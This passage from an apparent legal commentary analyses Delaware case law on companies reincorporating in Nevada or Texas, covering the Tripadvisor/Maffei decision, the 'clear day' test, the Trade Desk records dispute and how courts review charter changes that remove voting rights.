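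The difficulty of measurement is a good reason to distrust any damages figure a court might produce, but a weaker reason to choose the business judgment rule. Under entire fairness, uncertainty normally counts against the defendants, and a court can examine the process without valuing anything. At Tripadvisor, the process amounted to a board recommendation and the controller's vote.

### What share prices show

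We can test Laster's proposal on Tripadvisor using the event study in the SMU Corporate Governance Initiative's *Cross-firm empirical evidence* (2026). An event study compares a company's share price on the day of an announcement with the price predicted from the wider market's movement. Tripadvisor's shares did 0.46% worse than predicted on April 26, 2023, the day of its proxy statement. The p-value was 0.87, which means a gap at least that large would occur by chance on about 87% of ordinary days.

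Those two numbers imply that Tripadvisor's shares typically differed from the prediction by nearly 3% a day, so the change of law would have had to cost stockholders more than 5% of the company's value to stand out from that daily variation. For a company worth $2 billion, that is over $100 million. Some investors probably also knew about the move before April 26, since Liberty TripAdvisor's proxy statement is dated April 21 and the plaintiffs sued the same day. On this evidence, the Supreme Court was right to doubt that one company's share price could settle the question.

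Averaging over many companies removes some of the noise. The SMU Corporate Governance Initiative studied 47 companies that had announced moves, mostly to Nevada or Texas, and found an average stock-price reaction of −0.22% on the day of the announcement. For the 31 companies whose moves had already been decided, the average on the day of the outcome was +0.16%. Neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero.

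Moving may still cost stockholders money, because the study could reliably detect only an average effect of about 1.1% or more, while earlier research on corporate governance typically finds effects between 0.2% and 0.5%. A 0.5% loss would cost the stockholders of a $10 billion company $50 million. The sample also leaves out companies that considered moving and decided against it, perhaps because they expected investors to object. The researchers had corrected many of their announcement dates and still had to verify the dates for about 30 companies.

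The study is therefore evidence against the claim that every move causes large losses, but it provides little evidence about small losses or which companies suffer them. An average could also hide opposite effects if some companies gain from fewer lawsuits while others lose because their controllers face fewer constraints. Neither court needed to decide whether investors value Nevada companies less than Delaware ones, as the plaintiffs had alleged. The broader question of whether a company's state of incorporation matters is contested, according to *Corporate Law History* (2026), the SMU Cox Corporate Governance Initiative's survey of research going back to 1932.

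### Nevada's defense of its law

In June 2024, the State of Nevada (2024) filed a brief supporting the defendants. It objected that Laster had relied on the plaintiffs' description of Nevada as a place with no liability, when he could have read the state's statute.

Nevada argued that the statute's exceptions for intentional misconduct, fraud and knowing violations of law still allow lawsuits over most disloyalty, because self-dealing is usually intentional. It cited a lawsuit against the directors of Wynn Resorts, a casino company, over alleged sexual misconduct by its chief executive. The case survived a motion to dismiss in Nevada and settled for $41 million.

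The argument has a gap, because a person can enter a deal intentionally without intending any misconduct. Suppose a director leases a building to the company for $3 million a year more than the market rent, honestly believing that the rent is fair. In Delaware, if entire fairness applies, that belief is no defense, and the director could have to repay the difference. In Nevada, stockholders would apparently have to prove that the director knew the rent was unfair. Managers presented a difference of this kind to the Tripadvisor boards as an advantage of moving.

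Nevada also defended the difference as a reasonable policy. Lawsuits cost companies money even when the defendants win. In a Tesla case, all the directors except Elon Musk settled for $60 million, and the plaintiffs then lost against Musk at trial. Nevada's rules on access to company records follow similar reasoning. A stockholder who sues for records and wins can recover legal fees, but one who loses must pay the company's. Nevada argued that these choices benefit companies and all their stockholders, so directors get no special benefit from them.

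The brief mainly predicted that Laster's ruling would create an "exit tax": lawyers would sue almost every company that tried to leave Delaware, and many companies would pay to settle. Nevada pointed to what happened after 2017, when the Delaware Supreme Court applied entire fairness to directors' decisions about their own pay. Of the ten companies that paid their directors the highest retainers in one survey, five were Delaware corporations. Three of those five settled lawsuits after the ruling, and a fourth had settled one earlier. This is good evidence that a strict standard attracts lawsuits, but it doesn't show that the lawsuits were baseless, since excessive pay is most likely at the companies that pay their directors the most.

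Laster had instead predicted that if controllers could weaken investors' rights just by reincorporating elsewhere, investors would demand higher returns from Delaware companies to make up for the risk, making it more expensive for those companies to raise money. Nevada thought that founders would avoid Delaware if they feared they could never leave. Both effects are plausible, and neither side offered figures showing which is larger.

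### Comity between states

Nevada's other main argument was comity, the respect that one state's courts show for another state's laws. A Delaware judge who awards damages for a move to Nevada has to decide how much worse Nevada's law is for stockholders. Nevada warned that other states could judge Delaware's law the same way. For example, a California company that moves to Delaware takes away its stockholders' chance of a jury trial, because the Court of Chancery has no juries. On Laster's reasoning, a California court might hold the company's directors responsible for that loss.

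Laster had tried to avoid this problem by making the test depend on what stockholders lose, wherever the company goes. A Delaware corporation can convert into a limited liability company, whose governing agreement can eliminate fiduciary duties. Laster said that such a conversion would get the same scrutiny even though the company never left Delaware. He also found only that the plaintiffs' allegations made it reasonable to infer that Nevada's law was weaker, and the defendants could have tried to disprove this later in the case.

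That answers the charge of discrimination against Nevada, but a court would still have had to compare the two states' laws before awarding damages. The Supreme Court said that its decision served comity by avoiding this comparison, but that comity was not an independent ground for reversing Laster. A company that commits a clear breach of duty while leaving Delaware therefore can't rely on comity alone to defeat a lawsuit.

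### What the Supreme Court held

Justice Karen Valihura's opinion for the court described the issue as narrow. It held that the business judgment rule applied because the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged a material, non-ratable benefit. They had not alleged that the boards were trying to avoid an existing or threatened lawsuit, or that they had a particular transaction in mind. *No Exit Tax*, a summary of the decision by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, also ties the holding to the absence of such allegations. The court said a different standard of review could apply if directors or a controller had taken concrete steps toward a disloyal transaction before the move.

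The court ruled before any trial that these allegations were insufficient. No court found as a fact that Nevada's law was equivalent to Delaware's or that the move left stockholders no worse off. A stockholder with evidence of bad faith, for example, could still try to rebut the business judgment rule.

The ruling was also about exposure to lawsuits. The plaintiffs did not complain that the new charters took away a vote, a board seat or a veto, so the court did not decide which standard would apply if a reincorporation did that. Laster had thought it obvious that cutting back those governance rights would trigger entire fairness. The Supreme Court mentioned his view but neither adopted nor rejected it.

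The court's reasoning fits less well when a reincorporation removes a specific right from the charter. In TripAdvisor's case, nobody could say when stockholders would next need to sue Maffei or what a Nevada court would do. But if a new charter omits a clause that lets one class of stock elect three directors, that class loses the right on a known date. A judge can see the loss by comparing the two charters, without deciding whether Delaware or Nevada has better law. The holders would still have to show that the directors or the controller gained something from it.

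### Criticism and defense

Much of the academic argument is about whether Nevada's law protects directors as much as the plaintiffs claimed. Barzuza (2024), in *Nevada v. Delaware*, supported Laster's view that moving to Nevada is a self-dealing transaction, and predicted that competition from Nevada could push Delaware to relax its own law. Barzuza (2026), in a later summary of this research also titled *Nevada v. Delaware*, argued that Nevada effectively closes the courts to stockholders, because they must allege intentional wrongdoing to survive a motion to dismiss but are denied access to the company records that might reveal it.

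If this is right, the protection is worth more than the Supreme Court implied by comparing it with ordinary insurance and exculpation clauses, and it might matter even to a controller with no particular deal in mind. But the court objected mainly that the plaintiffs had identified no particular lawsuit or transaction, and a harsher account of Nevada's law would not have changed that.

Nevada's defenders dispute Barzuza's account. *How Misinformation Is Muddying the Dexit Debate*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, accuses her article of false quotations and of misdescribing Nevada's law and practice. It argues that Nevada and Texas rely on statutory rules and private agreements where Delaware relies on judges' discretion. *Response to Michal Barzuza's Draft Article*, on the website of the Nevada law firm McDonald Carano, notes that other authors had repeatedly cited the article while it was still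 an unpublished draft. An article in *Delaware Lawyer* (2024), a magazine for the state's legal profession, agrees that Nevada relies on detailed statutes. It argues that Nevada competes by reducing the role of judges and fiduciary duties because Delaware's expert judges are hard to copy. It also calls Nevada a "lower-scrutiny jurisdiction", which is closer to Barzuza's view than to Nevada's brief.

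Practicing lawyers were more concerned with how companies could leave Delaware. After the first ruling, Weinstein, Epstein and Richter, in *Chancery Decision Heightens Litigation Risk Associated with Reincorporation from Delaware*, asked whether the result would change for a company that moved mainly for reasons that benefit every stockholder, such as less exposure to mass-injury lawsuits. The Supreme Court's ruling made that question less urgent. Writing a year later, Weinstein, Richter and Epstein, in *Delaware Supreme Court Overturns Tripadvisor Decision, Providing a Clearer Path for Reincorporation*, expected that the claims against Maffei and the directors would almost certainly fail. They also expected departures to remain few and come mainly from controlled companies.

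A post from the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2026) predicted a lasting division, with widely held companies staying in Delaware and controlled ones choosing Nevada or Texas. The prediction about controlled companies has held up better than the one about widely held companies. Nolledo and colleagues found that the companies moving in the 2025 annual meeting season generally had significant or controlling stockholders. However, Analysis Group counted twelve more departures by large public companies in the first half of 2026, most of them to Texas. The Maffei ruling probably made these moves easier, but Texas also changed its corporate law in 2025, so it is hard to say how much of the increase the ruling explains.

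### What Tripadvisor did next

While the appeal was pending, Tripadvisor agreed to buy its parent, Liberty TripAdvisor. A committee of independent Tripadvisor directors unanimously recommended the deal, according to O'Melveny, a law firm that represented Maffei and Liberty TripAdvisor in the lawsuit. Potter Anderson, another of their law firms, put the deal's total value at about $435 million. Liberty TripAdvisor's common stockholders received about $20 million of this, or roughly 26 cents a share, and most of the rest went to repay its debt.

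The companies announced the agreement in December 2024, after the oral argument. The plaintiffs then asked the Supreme Court to dismiss the appeal without ruling on Laster's decision, because Tripadvisor would soon have no controller who could exploit Nevada's law. The court refused because the merger had not yet closed and the claims against the directors did not depend on Tripadvisor having a controller.

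The merger closed on April 29, 2025, and Tripadvisor announced that it now had a single class of shares and no controlling stockholder. It became a Nevada corporation the same day, based on the vote that Liberty TripAdvisor had carried almost two years earlier. The directors got the protection they had sought, but Maffei's control ended at the same time, so there was no chance to see how a controller would have used it.

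## Deciding whether the move was made on a clear day

After the Tripadvisor ruling, stockholders who object that a move will protect the directors or the controller from lawsuits have to point to a particular lawsuit or transaction. The Delaware Supreme Court found no such allegation in Tripadvisor's case and said the record suggested a "clear day". On a clear day, nobody has filed or threatened a lawsuit that the move would affect, and neither the directors nor the controller are planning a particular transaction that it would help.

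Delaware judges had used the term "clear day" before, notably in disputes over board elections. Many companies have bylaws that require stockholders to announce their director nominees in advance. Courts have upheld these bylaws when the board adopted them before any contest was in sight. The Supreme Court wrote in *Coster v. UIP* that "the skies were cloudy, and it was raining" when a board already faced a serious campaign against it. Directors who adopt a rule before they know whom it will affect are less likely to be aiming it at anyone.

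### Three questions about timing

To apply the ruling to another company, a judge would have to ask three questions about the time when the directors approved the move:

1. Had anyone filed or threatened a lawsuit against the directors or the controller that the move would weaken?
2. Had the directors or the controller already done something that could lead to such a lawsuit?
3. Did they have a particular transaction in mind that would be safer for them under the new state's law?

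If any answer is "yes", the stockholder must still show that the protection was material to the person who stood to gain. If every answer is "no", a challenge based only on protection from lawsuits will probably fail on a motion to dismiss.

For a conversion, planned transactions will usually matter more than old claims, because Delaware law still governs events before the move. But a conversion might make an old claim harder to bring, for instance if the new charter requires stockholders to have a minimum holding to sue on the company's behalf, as Texas law allows.

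### Cases about protection against future claims

The Supreme Court based its distinction on earlier cases in which directors and controllers had given themselves other kinds of legal protection. In three of them, the protection covered the future and the Court of Chancery declined to apply strict review.

The board in *Orloff v. Shulman* (2005) adopted a bylaw on advancement, the company's payment of directors' legal costs during a lawsuit. It also approved an exculpation clause for breaches of the duty of care. Two months before the board adopted the clause, stockholder George Orloff had sued for access to the company's records. The plaintiffs argued that the directors knew they were in imminent danger of being sued and were protecting themselves. The court rejected both challenges. The bylaw applied to legal costs "sometime in the future", not to a particular bill, and two decisions from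 1989 and 1990 had already rejected the same argument about exculpation clauses.

*Sutherland v. Sutherland* (2010) was similar. The plaintiff complained that the defendants had added an exculpation clause to shield themselves after the plaintiff sued for company records. The court followed *Orloff* and dismissed the claim, reasoning that adopting the clause was not wrongful even if the defendants had recognized that it might benefit them personally.

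In *Underbrink v. Warrior Energy Services* (2008), the company itself attacked the protection, an advancement bylaw that its directors had adopted in 2006 before leaving the board. When plaintiffs in Texas sued the former directors, the company refused to pay the directors' costs, arguing that they had known they were targets when they adopted the bylaw. The court found that they had faced at most an "imminent threat of litigation". They were not yet defendants in the Texas case, so they had not voted to pay for a particular proceeding. The court found the bylaw reasonable and applied the business judgment rule.

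### Cases about existing claims

The Court of Chancery was much stricter when the protection covered past conduct. In *In re Riverstone National* (2016), stockholders told the directors they were investigating whether the directors had taken for themselves an opportunity to invest in Invitation Homes, a home-rental company. Shortly afterward, the board signed a merger agreement that released any claims over that investment. The merger also ended the stockholders' ability to sue on the company's behalf, so nobody could pursue the claim.

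*Riverstone* sets out fairly exactly what a plaintiff must allege in such a case. A claim against the director must exist that would survive a motion to dismiss, and the director must have known about it while negotiating the deal. The possible liability must have been material to that director, and the deal must have extinguished the claim. If this is true of a majority of the directors, the business judgment rule no longer protects the decision.

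In *Bamford v. Penfold* (2022), a controller named Manheim faced claims that he had been disloyal. He adopted a provision that eliminated liability for disloyalty, including disloyalty that predated it. Its terms protected everyone it covered equally, but the court applied entire fairness because Manheim was the one who benefited, having engaged in misconduct and risked a lawsuit.

In *Harris v. Harris* (2023), the defendants reincorporated the company by merging it into an entity elsewhere. Their advisers thought the merger would end the plaintiffs' standing to sue on the company's behalf over earlier events. The court held that escaping such a lawsuit can be a unique benefit to the fiduciaries who approve the merger.

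| Case | Had anyone complained or sued? | Could the measure defeat a claim over past conduct? | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Orloff* | Yes, a stockholder had sued for records | No | Business judgment |
| *Underbrink* | At most, someone had threatened a lawsuit | No, it only paid legal costs | Business judgment |
| *Sutherland* | Yes, a stockholder had sued for records | No | Business judgment |
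| *Riverstone* | Yes, stockholders had raised a specific claim | Yes | Entire fairness |
| *Bamford* | Yes, the controller faced disloyalty claims | Yes | Entire fairness |
| *Harris* | Yes, litigation was in prospect | Yes | Entire fairness |

The label "clear day" is therefore a little misleading, because all six cases had some sign of trouble. The standard depended on whether the measure could defeat a claim over something that had already happened. Stockholders sued for records in both *Orloff* and *Riverstone*. But the Delaware statute does not let an exculpation clause cover past conduct, whereas the *Riverstone* release was written to cover it.

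The cases also leave some doubt about whether a threatened lawsuit is enough for strict review. In *Underbrink*, an imminent threat was not enough. But the Supreme Court's decision in Tripadvisor's case relied on the absence of "existing or threatened litigation", which implies that a threat can count. The two cases are probably best reconciled by noting that the bylaw in *Underbrink* paid legal fees and left the underlying claim intact. A move that would defeat a threatened claim is more like the merger in *Riverstone*.

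### Footnote 249 and planned transactions

None of the defendants in the six cases were seeking protection for a deal they were still planning. The Supreme Court addressed that possibility in footnote 249 of its ruling, noting that the Tripadvisor plaintiffs had not alleged any "articulable, material steps" in connection with a transaction after the conversion. The court said that if directors or controllers took such steps before the move "in furtherance of breaching their fiduciary duties", the standard of review "could be different", even if they completed the transaction afterward. It expressly left the point undecided, but added that Delaware law could still govern what they had done before the move.

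Suppose a company moves to Nevada in March and buys its controller's private aircraft business in October. A court would probably consider it a material step toward the purchase if the company had hired a bank in January to value the business, but not if a director had only remarked then that the business would be a good fit. An understanding to wait until after the move is a harder case, because it might be the strongest evidence of a plan and yet not appear in the minutes.

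The words about breaching fiduciary duties are also difficult to apply. Buying a business from a controller is not in itself a breach, even in Delaware, where the defendants might prove that the price and process were fair. They could argue that preparing for a deal that the new state allows is not a step toward a breach. If courts accepted this argument, the footnote would be nearly useless, since the new state's more lenient law is the reason fiduciaries would delay a deal until after a move. It makes more sense to ask whether the fiduciaries planned to avoid a safeguard that Delaware would have applied.

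The main text of the ruling is more helpful to stockholders. In it, the court relied on the lack of any allegation that the conversions "were made in contemplation of any particular transaction" and did not say that the transaction had to be a breach.

### The Trade Desk's expiring voting stock

The Trade Desk, the advertising company in *Gunderson*, is a good test of these ideas. Jeff Green controls it mainly through his Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Since 2016, the company's charter has provided for those extra votes to end, originally by converting every Class B share into an ordinary Class A share once Class B fell below 10% of the total.

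By 2020 that point was approaching. Green stopped selling shares and emailed the other directors to propose a meeting about "what to do next", according to *Appellant Richard Scarantino’s Corrected Opening Brief* (2026). A special committee of directors negotiated a new arrangement, under which the Class B shares would convert on December 22, 2025. A majority of the stockholders unaffiliated with Green approved it, and in 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a lawsuit challenging it.

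The company left Delaware about a year before the new deadline. The following dates come from the court rulings and the briefs each side later filed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 to May 2024 | A board committee considers another extension of the Class B stock |
| April 23, 2024 | The board first discusses leaving Delaware |
| September 20, 2024 | The board approves a conversion to Nevada |
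| October 21, 2024 | Richard Scarantino, a stockholder with 52 shares, demands company records |
| November 15, 2024 | The conversion takes effect |
| January 30, 2025 | The board discusses an extension again |
| February 28, 2025 | The board forms a committee to negotiate one |
| July 14, 2025 | The company proposes an extension to December 22, 2035 |
| September 16, 2025 | Stockholders approve the extension |

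Green gave up little for ten more years of Class B votes. The company would hold advisory votes on executive pay every year instead of every three years, and a lead independent director could call meetings, though those meetings could take no action. Unlike in 2020, the company did not require the other stockholders to approve the extension, and Green had about 48% of the votes.

Scarantino argued that this was the purpose of the move. He said that a Delaware court would have reviewed an extension for entire fairness unless the company had made it conditional on the other stockholders' approval, and that Nevada requires neither the review nor the approval. Delaware relaxed its approval rule by statute in 2025, but the directors could hardly have counted on that when they voted to leave in September 2024.

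### Whether The Trade Desk moved on a clear day

Loren Mitchell, a magistrate in the Court of Chancery, whose reports the court's judges can review, was the first court officer to consider the question. Mitchell (2025), in *Richard Scarantino v. The Trade Desk, Inc*, applied footnote 249 less than six months after the Supreme Court wrote it. She considered the company's earlier delay of the Class B deadline, the new proposal soon after the move, and the benefit to Green. She concluded that it was reasonable to be concerned that the decision to leave "was not made on a clear day".

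Her finding has limited weight. Scarantino was asking for records, so he needed only a "credible basis" to suspect wrongdoing, the lowest burden of proof in Delaware law. Mitchell noted that evidence can meet it even if it falls far short of supporting an actual claim. The company did not challenge the finding, so the judges who reviewed her report never had to decide whether she was right.

The company looks fairly safe on pending lawsuits. Stockholders had sued over a large grant of stock options to Green. The Court of Chancery dismissed that suit in February 2025, so it was probably pending when the company left Delaware. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal on November 6, 2025, as reported in Akin Gump's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Chancery Court’s Dismissal in Trade Desk Derivative Suit*. Delaware courts therefore kept handling the case for a year after the conversion,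 and there is no sign that the move weakened it.

A stockholder had also sued over the move itself before the vote. Bloomberg Government's *Trade Desk's Jeff Green Sued Over Delaware-to-Nevada Relocation* (2024) describes the allegation that Green wanted to escape Delaware's limits on self-dealing. That suit should not count against the company, because the directors can't have decided to move in order to avoid a lawsuit over the move. If it did, any stockholder could get stricter review by suing.

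There was no obvious claim over past conduct either, because the challenge to the 2020 extension had failed. The case depends on whether the directors had the 2025 extension in mind when they approved the move.

Several facts suggest that the move was not made on a clear day. The committee considering an extension was still meeting when the board began to discuss leaving Delaware, and the company did not disclose that the committee existed until July 2025. The board returned to the extension within eleven weeks of the conversion. Scarantino added that the law firm that had represented Green in the 2020 negotiations advised the company on the move. He also pointed out that the company had praised Green's ability to "see around corners" when it asked stockholders to approve the 2020 extension, the move and the 2025 extension.

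The Trade Desk's *Appellee's Answering Brief* (2026) responds that none of the records the company had produced about the move showed the directors discussing Green's stock or its expiration at a meeting where they discussed the move. The board's outside expert, the law professor Steven Davidoff Solomon, wrote a 44-page memorandum on reincorporation that did not suggest using a move to extend the Class B stock. The new Nevada charter kept the December 2025 deadline, and the company told stockholders before the vote that the board might reconsider the deadline whether or not the move passed.

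This point is weaker than it sounds. The company had searched for records about the move, and it did not produce the board's records about the Class B stock until December 23, 2025, too late for the judges to consider them. The board could also have preferred to extend the deadline in Nevada, where it would be easier, even though stockholders were told that it might do so in either state.

The company has a better argument in that the first committee disbanded four months before the board approved the move. Directors with a firm plan might have kept the committee going. But they might also have ended its work because they expected to carry out the plan under Nevada law. The public record doesn't show which explanation is correct.

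Even so, the allegations are far more specific than those in Tripadvisor's case. They concern a named transaction, in which Green would keep control that he was otherwise due to lose. The board also knew that it would have to extend the stock by December 2025, about 13 months after the conversion, or let it expire. A charter deadline like this makes it hard for directors to say that they had no particular transaction in view. A complaint based on these facts would have a reasonable chance of surviving a motion to dismiss, though a judge could still decide that a disbanded committee's work was not a step toward the later extension.

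### What stockholders can inspect before they sue

Most of the evidence about what directors had in mind is in the company's own files. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute gives stockholders a limited right to inspect those files before they sue. A stockholder must send a written demand with a proper purpose, such as investigating wrongdoing, and show a credible basis for suspecting it. The stockholder must also prove that each category of records requested is essential to that purpose.

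Delaware courts distinguish formal board materials, such as minutes, resolutions and presentations to the board, from informal ones, such as emails between directors. Will (2025) explained in *Richard Scarantino v. The Trade Desk, Inc* that a stockholder often gets only formal materials. A court orders a company to hand over emails only in "atypical circumstances", for example when a board neglects corporate formalities or does its formal business by email.

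The leading example is *KT4 Partners v. Palantir Technologies* (2019), in which the company had a history of ignoring formalities and had no board-level documents on the subject. In a case about Facebook, the court ordered the company to produce emails because it had redacted its minutes so heavily that they revealed almost nothing. In a case about CBS, the court ordered the company to produce a narrow set of messages from the 28 days around a suspicious committee meeting. A director with a conflict of interest attended that meeting, and the company's top lawyer resigned right after it.

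The Trade Desk voluntarily gave Scarantino 521 pages about the move. After a half-day trial, Mitchell also ordered the company to produce formal board records about the Class B stock, but she denied his request for emails. He asked Vice Chancellor Lori Will to overrule her on that point.

Scarantino argued that the minutes from April to July 2024 recorded almost nothing and that the board's stated reasons for moving were a pretext. Will rejected both arguments. She reasoned that the early discussions were preliminary and that the board was receiving detailed presentations by August. The board had also described its strategy in the same words for years, which suggested "a consistent corporate philosophy rather than a cover-up". Green's email to the board in 2020 did not show that the directors had abandoned formal procedures in 2024. She added that if stockholders could get emails just by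 calling a decision pretextual, every inspection would become as broad as the evidence-gathering in a full lawsuit.

Scarantino appealed. His best argument was that the company had still not handed over its formal records about the Class B stock, so no court could know whether they were adequate. He noted that the Court of Chancery had once found only three substantive sentences in the minutes of a meeting of the 2020 committee. The company replied that the judges had relied on evidence at trial that the board kept proper records. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision for the reasons Will had given, in a short order dated June 26, *Richard Scarantino v. The Trade Desk, Inc* (2026).

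The legislature tightened the limits on stockholder demands when it amended section 220 in March 2025. The old version applied to Scarantino only because he sent his demand before February 17 of that year. The amended statute defines the books and records a stockholder can inspect. According to The Trade Desk, a stockholder who wants informal records must also meet a higher evidentiary standard than before. Courts still have some power to respond when a company's formal records are missing. In *Moran v. Unation* (2025), a company ignored both the demand and the lawsuit, and the court awarded the stockholder the "functional equivalents" of missing records.

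These limits make the clear-day test harder for stockholders to use. Careful directors are least likely to record an improper plan in formal minutes, and some of the clearest evidence of what Green wanted in 2020 came from his emails. But a complaint only has to support a reasonable inference of wrongdoing, and stockholders can get emails later if the complaint survives a motion to dismiss. Much of the timeline in this case came from the company's own proxy statements.

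A demand should therefore name the suspected transaction as well as the move. Mitchell awarded Scarantino board records about the Class B stock, but Will noted that his original demand had not asked for them and that he had obtained more than he was entitled to. Sending the demand before the conversion takes effect, as Scarantino did, also helps, because a stockholder who waits may have to rely on the new state's inspection law.

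Scarantino joined the *Gunderson* lawsuit in May 2025 only to pause it until his inspection was complete. The Supreme Court's order settled the dispute over inspection 20 months after his demand and nine months after stockholders had approved the extension. The court did not decide whether the directors' reasons for moving were genuine, a question Will had told Scarantino he could raise in a full lawsuit.

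## Moves that remove voting rights or other charter protections

The clear-day test works well for complaints about future lawsuits, because protection from a lawsuit is worth much more when someone already expects one. It works less well when the new charter omits a right that stockholders already hold. For example, a Delaware company's charter might require a two-thirds vote to amend it, let one class of stock elect three of the seven directors, and end the founder's extra votes in 2030. If the company converts into a Texas corporation whose charter contains none of these terms, all three disappear on the day the conversion takes effect.

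In *Maffei*, the Delaware Supreme Court left open which standard of review applies to a reincorporation that removes voting rights or other charter protections, and no later ruling has clearly settled the question. There is a reasonable argument for each of the three standards. The older cases suggest that the answer will depend mainly on who gains from the removal and whether that person controls the company or sits on its board.

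### The case for the business judgment rule

Entire fairness applies when a fiduciary gets something that the other stockholders don't, not merely when some stockholders lose something. Suppose a company with no controller moves to Texas and drops an early investor's veto over new share issues. The other stockholders gain a little freedom, and the directors may gain nothing for themselves. After *Maffei*, the investor would have trouble overcoming the business judgment rule, however valuable the veto was.

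*Williams v. Geier* (1996) is the best precedent for defendants who do gain something. The Geier family held more than half of the votes in the machine-tool maker Cincinnati Milacron. The company amended its charter to give every existing share ten votes. If a share was sold, it carried only one vote until the buyer had held it for three years.

A simplified example shows how much this could help a family that never sells. Suppose the family owns 50 of a company's 100 shares, and half of the other 50 change hands within three years. The family then has 500 votes and everyone else has 275, so its voting power has risen from 50% to about 65% without buying any shares. It could sell 20 of its 50 shares and still have a narrow majority of the votes.

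The Delaware Supreme Court nonetheless applied the business judgment rule. On its face, the amendment offered every stockholder the same terms as the family, since anyone who kept their shares kept ten votes per share. The plaintiff had no evidence that the directors had acted to entrench themselves. A majority of the votes had approved the amendment, and the court counted the family's votes toward that majority.

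Defendants could describe many deletions in the same way. Without a two-thirds rule, any group of stockholders with a majority can amend the charter, whether or not the group includes the founder. The benefit to a large holder may also be uncertain. A founder gains from removing the rule only if the founder later wants an amendment that would have failed under it, and the *Maffei* court declined to count benefits that depended on unspecified future events.

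Comity helps the defendants less here than it did in *Maffei*. Neither Texas nor Nevada requires a company to abolish a class's board seats when it reincorporates there, so a judge who objects to the loss is criticizing the charter's drafters, not the other state's legislature. But some governance rights change because the new state's statute is different. Under Delaware law, a majority of the votes can usually remove a director, while Nevada law requires two thirds. A stockholder who challenged that change would be asking a Delaware judge to find Nevada's rule worse than Delaware's, which is the kind of comparison the Supreme Court wanted to avoid.

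### The case for entire fairness

In the Tripadvisor case, Laster thought entire fairness would clearly apply if a controller used a conversion to take away the other stockholders' economic or governance rights, such as dividends or votes. He tried to extend that rule to litigation rights.

The Delaware Supreme Court rejected the extension, but most of its reasons do not apply to the easy cases. The court found the effect on future lawsuits too speculative, but when a move deletes a voting right, stockholders lose that right on the day of the move.

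The benefit to a controller can be almost as definite, because weakening one holder's vote strengthens another's. For example, if a new charter drops a two-thirds requirement, a founder with 49% of the votes can rewrite the rest of it with almost no outside support. The founder may or may not use that power, but has it as soon as the new charter takes effect.

#### How later courts read *Williams*

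The plaintiffs would first have to distinguish *Williams*. In *In re Match Group, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2024), a case about the separation of a dating-app company from its controller, the Delaware Supreme Court held that entire fairness presumptively applies to any transaction in which a controller receives a non-ratable benefit. It explained *Williams* as a case in which the controller had received none. On that reading, *Williams* does not exempt charter changes or changes approved by a stockholder vote, and a court must still ask whether the controller received a non-ratable benefit.

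The Court of Chancery had already found in *IRA Trust FBO Bobbie Ahmed v. Crane* (2017) that keeping control can be such a benefit. NRG Energy controlled NRG Yield, which kept issuing shares to pay for acquisitions. Each issue diluted NRG's votes, and NRG would eventually have lost its majority. NRG Yield therefore created shares with one hundredth of a vote each and distributed them to all stockholders in proportion to their holdings. It could then pay for acquisitions with these low-vote shares, which would barely dilute NRG's voting power.

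All of NRG Yield's stockholders got the same terms, as Cincinnati Milacron's stockholders had in *Williams*. The court still held that NRG had received a unique benefit, because only NRG had control to preserve. But it dismissed the lawsuit because a committee of independent directors and a majority of the unaffiliated stockholders had both approved the plan.

The easiest way to reconcile the two cases is to ask what would have happened without the charter change. The Geier family already had a majority and was in no evident danger of losing it, whereas NRG was on course to lose control until the new shares prevented that. A conversion that deletes the 2030 deadline in the example above is much closer to *Crane*, because the founder would otherwise lose the extra votes on a known date.

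#### How nonvoting shares preserve control

Founders of technology companies usually face a slightly different problem from NRG's. They want to sell shares, but they lose votes when they do. Suppose a founder owns 10 Class B shares with ten votes each and the public owns 90 Class A shares with one vote each. The founder has 100 of the 190 votes, or 53%. In many such companies, a Class B share becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it. If the founder sells one share, the founder has 90 of the 181 votes, which is no longer a majority.

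Now suppose the company first gives every stockholder one nonvoting share for each share they hold. The founder can sell all 10 of the new shares and still have 53% of the votes while owning 5% of the company instead of 10%. If the company repeats this, the founder can go down to 2.5%. The public receives nonvoting shares on the same terms as the founder both times, but it loses the prospect that selling shares would end the founder's control.

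Facebook planned a distribution of this kind in 2016. According to a Delaware court ruling, Mark Zuckerberg had enough votes to approve the necessary charter amendment himself, so the board was the only obstacle. The company's top lawyer recommended a special committee and warned that a similar plan at Google had led to a lawsuit and a settlement. Facebook abandoned its plan in 2017, shortly before a trial.

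The Google settlement is also relevant to the Supreme Court's doubts about measuring harm. Google agreed to compensate holders of the new nonvoting shares if those shares traded at a discount to the voting shares, and it paid them about $522 million in 2015. A court can therefore sometimes estimate the value of a vote by comparing the prices of two classes of the same company's stock. That method would work less well for a two-thirds rule or a board seat, since neither trades separately.

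#### When the directors are the ones who gain

A company without a controller can also face entire fairness review if too many of its directors benefit. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Guilbeau v. Footprint International Holdco, Inc.* (2026), early investors in a private company held Class A stock with special protections and a board seat. The company then raised money on terms that heavily diluted them. According to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), the financing eliminated all the Class A protections and removed the Class A director. The board then shrank from ten members to four, all with ties to the funds that provided the money.

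Laster applied entire fairness because half of the directors who approved the financing had a conflict, even though the company had nominally let all investors take part. He dismissed the claim against the alleged controller, so the directors' conflicts alone were enough to trigger that standard. The financing was not a reincorporation, and the 2025 amendments on conflicted transactions did not apply because the case was already pending, as Foley & Lardner's *Guilbeau v. Footprint Int'l Holdco, Inc* (2026) notes. Still, the Class A investors lost much the same things that a new charter can take away, and it is hard to see why a conversion with the same effect and the same directors should get easier review.

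The number of conflicted directors matters a great deal under this approach. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Chirag Mody v. Steven Aldrich* (2025), a stockholder objected to a plan to buy back Class A shares, arguing that it would delay the expiry of the Class B shares' extra votes. Four of the nine directors allegedly owned Class B shares. Even if all four were conflicted, the other five would be a majority, so the plaintiff would need to show that at least one of them lacked independence or that a controller was behind the plan.

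The argument for entire fairness also has limits. Sometimes the controller is the one who loses a right, for instance when a company moves and gives every share one vote. A court might also find a benefit immaterial if the lost right had little practical effect, such as a two-thirds rule in a company whose founder already holds 70% of the votes.

### The case for enhanced scrutiny

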